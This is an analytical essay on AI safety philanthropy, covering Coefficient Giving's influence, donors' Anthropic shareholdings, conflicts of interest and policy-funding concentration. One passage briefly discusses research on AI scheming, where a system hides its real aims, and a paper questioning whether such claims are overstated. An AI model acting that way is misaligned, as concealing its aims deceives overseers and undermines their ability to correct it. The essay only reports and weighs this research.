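People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of the field as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this definition. They don't study funding, but a donor who uses a narrower definition will leave out work that the simple one would include.

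### Topics that may get too much attention

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts inside an AI model do, is plausibly overfunded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who study language models complain that newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers and funders need recipients.

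Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this work in late 2025. That shows the fashion can change, but DeepMind has its own money and did not need a donor's approval.

Research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, may be biased towards alarm. A 2025 paper compares it with experiments from about 50 years ago that seemed to show apes learning language. The paper notes that most claims of scheming come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected superhuman AI soon. It takes the risk seriously and calls for more careful experiments.

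Working for an AI company brings a different bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. The article also shows a Coefficient-funded group criticising the field its funder supports.

### What the funder says, and where its grantees disagree

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient says the organization lacks the money, staff and knowledge to fund everything useful and turns down most of the proposals it sees. A refusal doesn't mean that Coefficient thinks the work is bad, because some projects suit other donors better. For example, a policy group outside the United States may do better with local money.

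He also says that Coefficient has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk. He would like several more funders as large as Good Ventures.

Habryka replied that outside donors were no real alternative, because about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI policy. Other donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's giving in 2025, so the 95% figure is now too high across all causes. AI groups may still have few alternatives, because much of the outside money was for other work.

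Funded groups disagree in public. MIRI's leaders want to stop the development of superintelligence, while others hope better language models will eventually do safety research. Some people in the field think OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful than rivals such as Meta, while others blame both companies for speeding up the race. Lightcone closed one of its main programmes partly because it feared it was helping AI advance faster.

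Opinion on open models, which anyone can download and modify, has also shifted. OpenAI intended to share its technology openly but changed its mind, partly because it feared misuse.

Muehlhauser says several grantees regularly criticise the leading AI companies in official statements, and he wants more of this. His team's list of examples wrongly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected it when Habryka asked. The remaining cases still count against the idea that grantees follow a script. But people can argue fiercely about how to prevent a catastrophe without thinking much about whether they have exaggerated the danger.

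### Who gains when Anthropic does well?

According to Protos, Forbes valued Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public a year later at a $1.5 trillion valuation. At that price, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion, more than Good Ventures' roughly $10 billion in assets in late 2025, though the actual stake may be much smaller.

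Moskovitz says he and his wife get "no personal benefit" from the Anthropic shares because they are now in a non-profit vehicle. But a higher share price still gives the couple more to donate, which could tempt them to go easy on Anthropic or to support rules that hurt its rivals more than Anthropic. Around 2024, Habryka thought grantees took a slight risk if they criticised Anthropic, especially if they told it to stop.

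Moskovitz's own statements point the other way. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that he has repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. He also used to be a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

Selling the shares or promising the proceeds to a cause unrelated to AI would be a stronger safeguard. Coefficient's arrangement with the Against Malaria Foundation makes such a promise for Coefficient's own AI investments, but it doesn't cover the couple's older stake.

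In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass went much further, claiming that the couple's Anthropic shares help to pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and for journalism about AI doom that raises the value of the shares. His post drew nearly five million views, and Protos did not verify his claims. Coefficient's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Bass is right that an evaluator's donors shouldn't profit from a favourable evaluation. His claim about journalism is much weaker, because frightening stories can also lead to regulation that lowers a company's value.

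Jaan Tallinn has a similar conflict. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, contributing $25 million. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres argues that people like Tallinn have done more than anyone to start the race they warn about. Their usual defence is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should do it first. This belief may bias donors as much as their shares in AI companies do, because it makes investing feel like safety work.

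The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 brought the couple no shares, but it gave them a reason to think well of the company, because criticising it would mean admitting that their grant had done harm. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, which could have made him too critical instead. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy was very nervous about criticism of OpenAI until OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, which ended the good relations between the two organisations.

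Family ties are harder to manage. While Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave him a reason to favour the company and the kind of safety research it does. He now works at Anthropic and no longer approves grants, but his former colleagues may still trust his judgement and his employer. The Alignment Research Center had a similar problem because its founder, Paul Christiano, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The center avoided Coefficient's money, which was a stronger safeguard than disclosing the marriage.

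### The next donors own AI shares

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this pledge was worth about $37.8 billion in February 2026. At Anthropic's IPO price, it is worth $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund.

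Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will also have money to give, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In February, Anthropic let some current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth of shares.

If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over 20 years, they would donate $5.6 billion a year, and a tenth of that would be $560 million, well above the $351 million that Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. But they may give more slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told WFTV that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". Some of the money will also go elsewhere, since at least one founder plans to support Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

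EA will probably still influence where much of the money goes. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei, who rejects the EA label, has signed Giving What We Can's pledge.

These gifts would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on Anthropic. Many donors would own shares in a company that their grantees study and sometimes want to restrict. They could also lose much of their money at the same time if the share price fell, as the collapse of FTX showed on a smaller scale.

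The policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *The Flood* in mid-2026 that this money could narrow the debate in Washington. Only a few safety groups there have the staff and political committees to spend large sums, so new donors will probably give to them. Those groups will grow, build a record that attracts more donors, and become harder for anyone with different ideas to challenge.

His example is the draft AI bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. It would have turned the most ambitious state safety laws into a federal one and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First network, ran adverts against Trahan that linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings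 and left out what the bill would do for safety.

Leicht thinks such attacks will scare off politicians who care about safety but would accept a compromise. He admits that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway. The groups were betting on getting a better deal later, and that bet looks stronger now than when he wrote, because AI became much more important to voters in September.

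He also fears a backlash if a few groups spend too much and too visibly. He says heavy spending by the industry has already made some candidates avoid talking about AI. Billions of dollars in gifts from Anthropic's staff would also give more material to the Trump adviser who wrote the memo against EA.

Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of policy groups before the money arrives, including some that can work with politicians the current groups can't reach. That would help only if the donors let those groups disagree with them. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may not want to pay for a campaign that could lower the share price.
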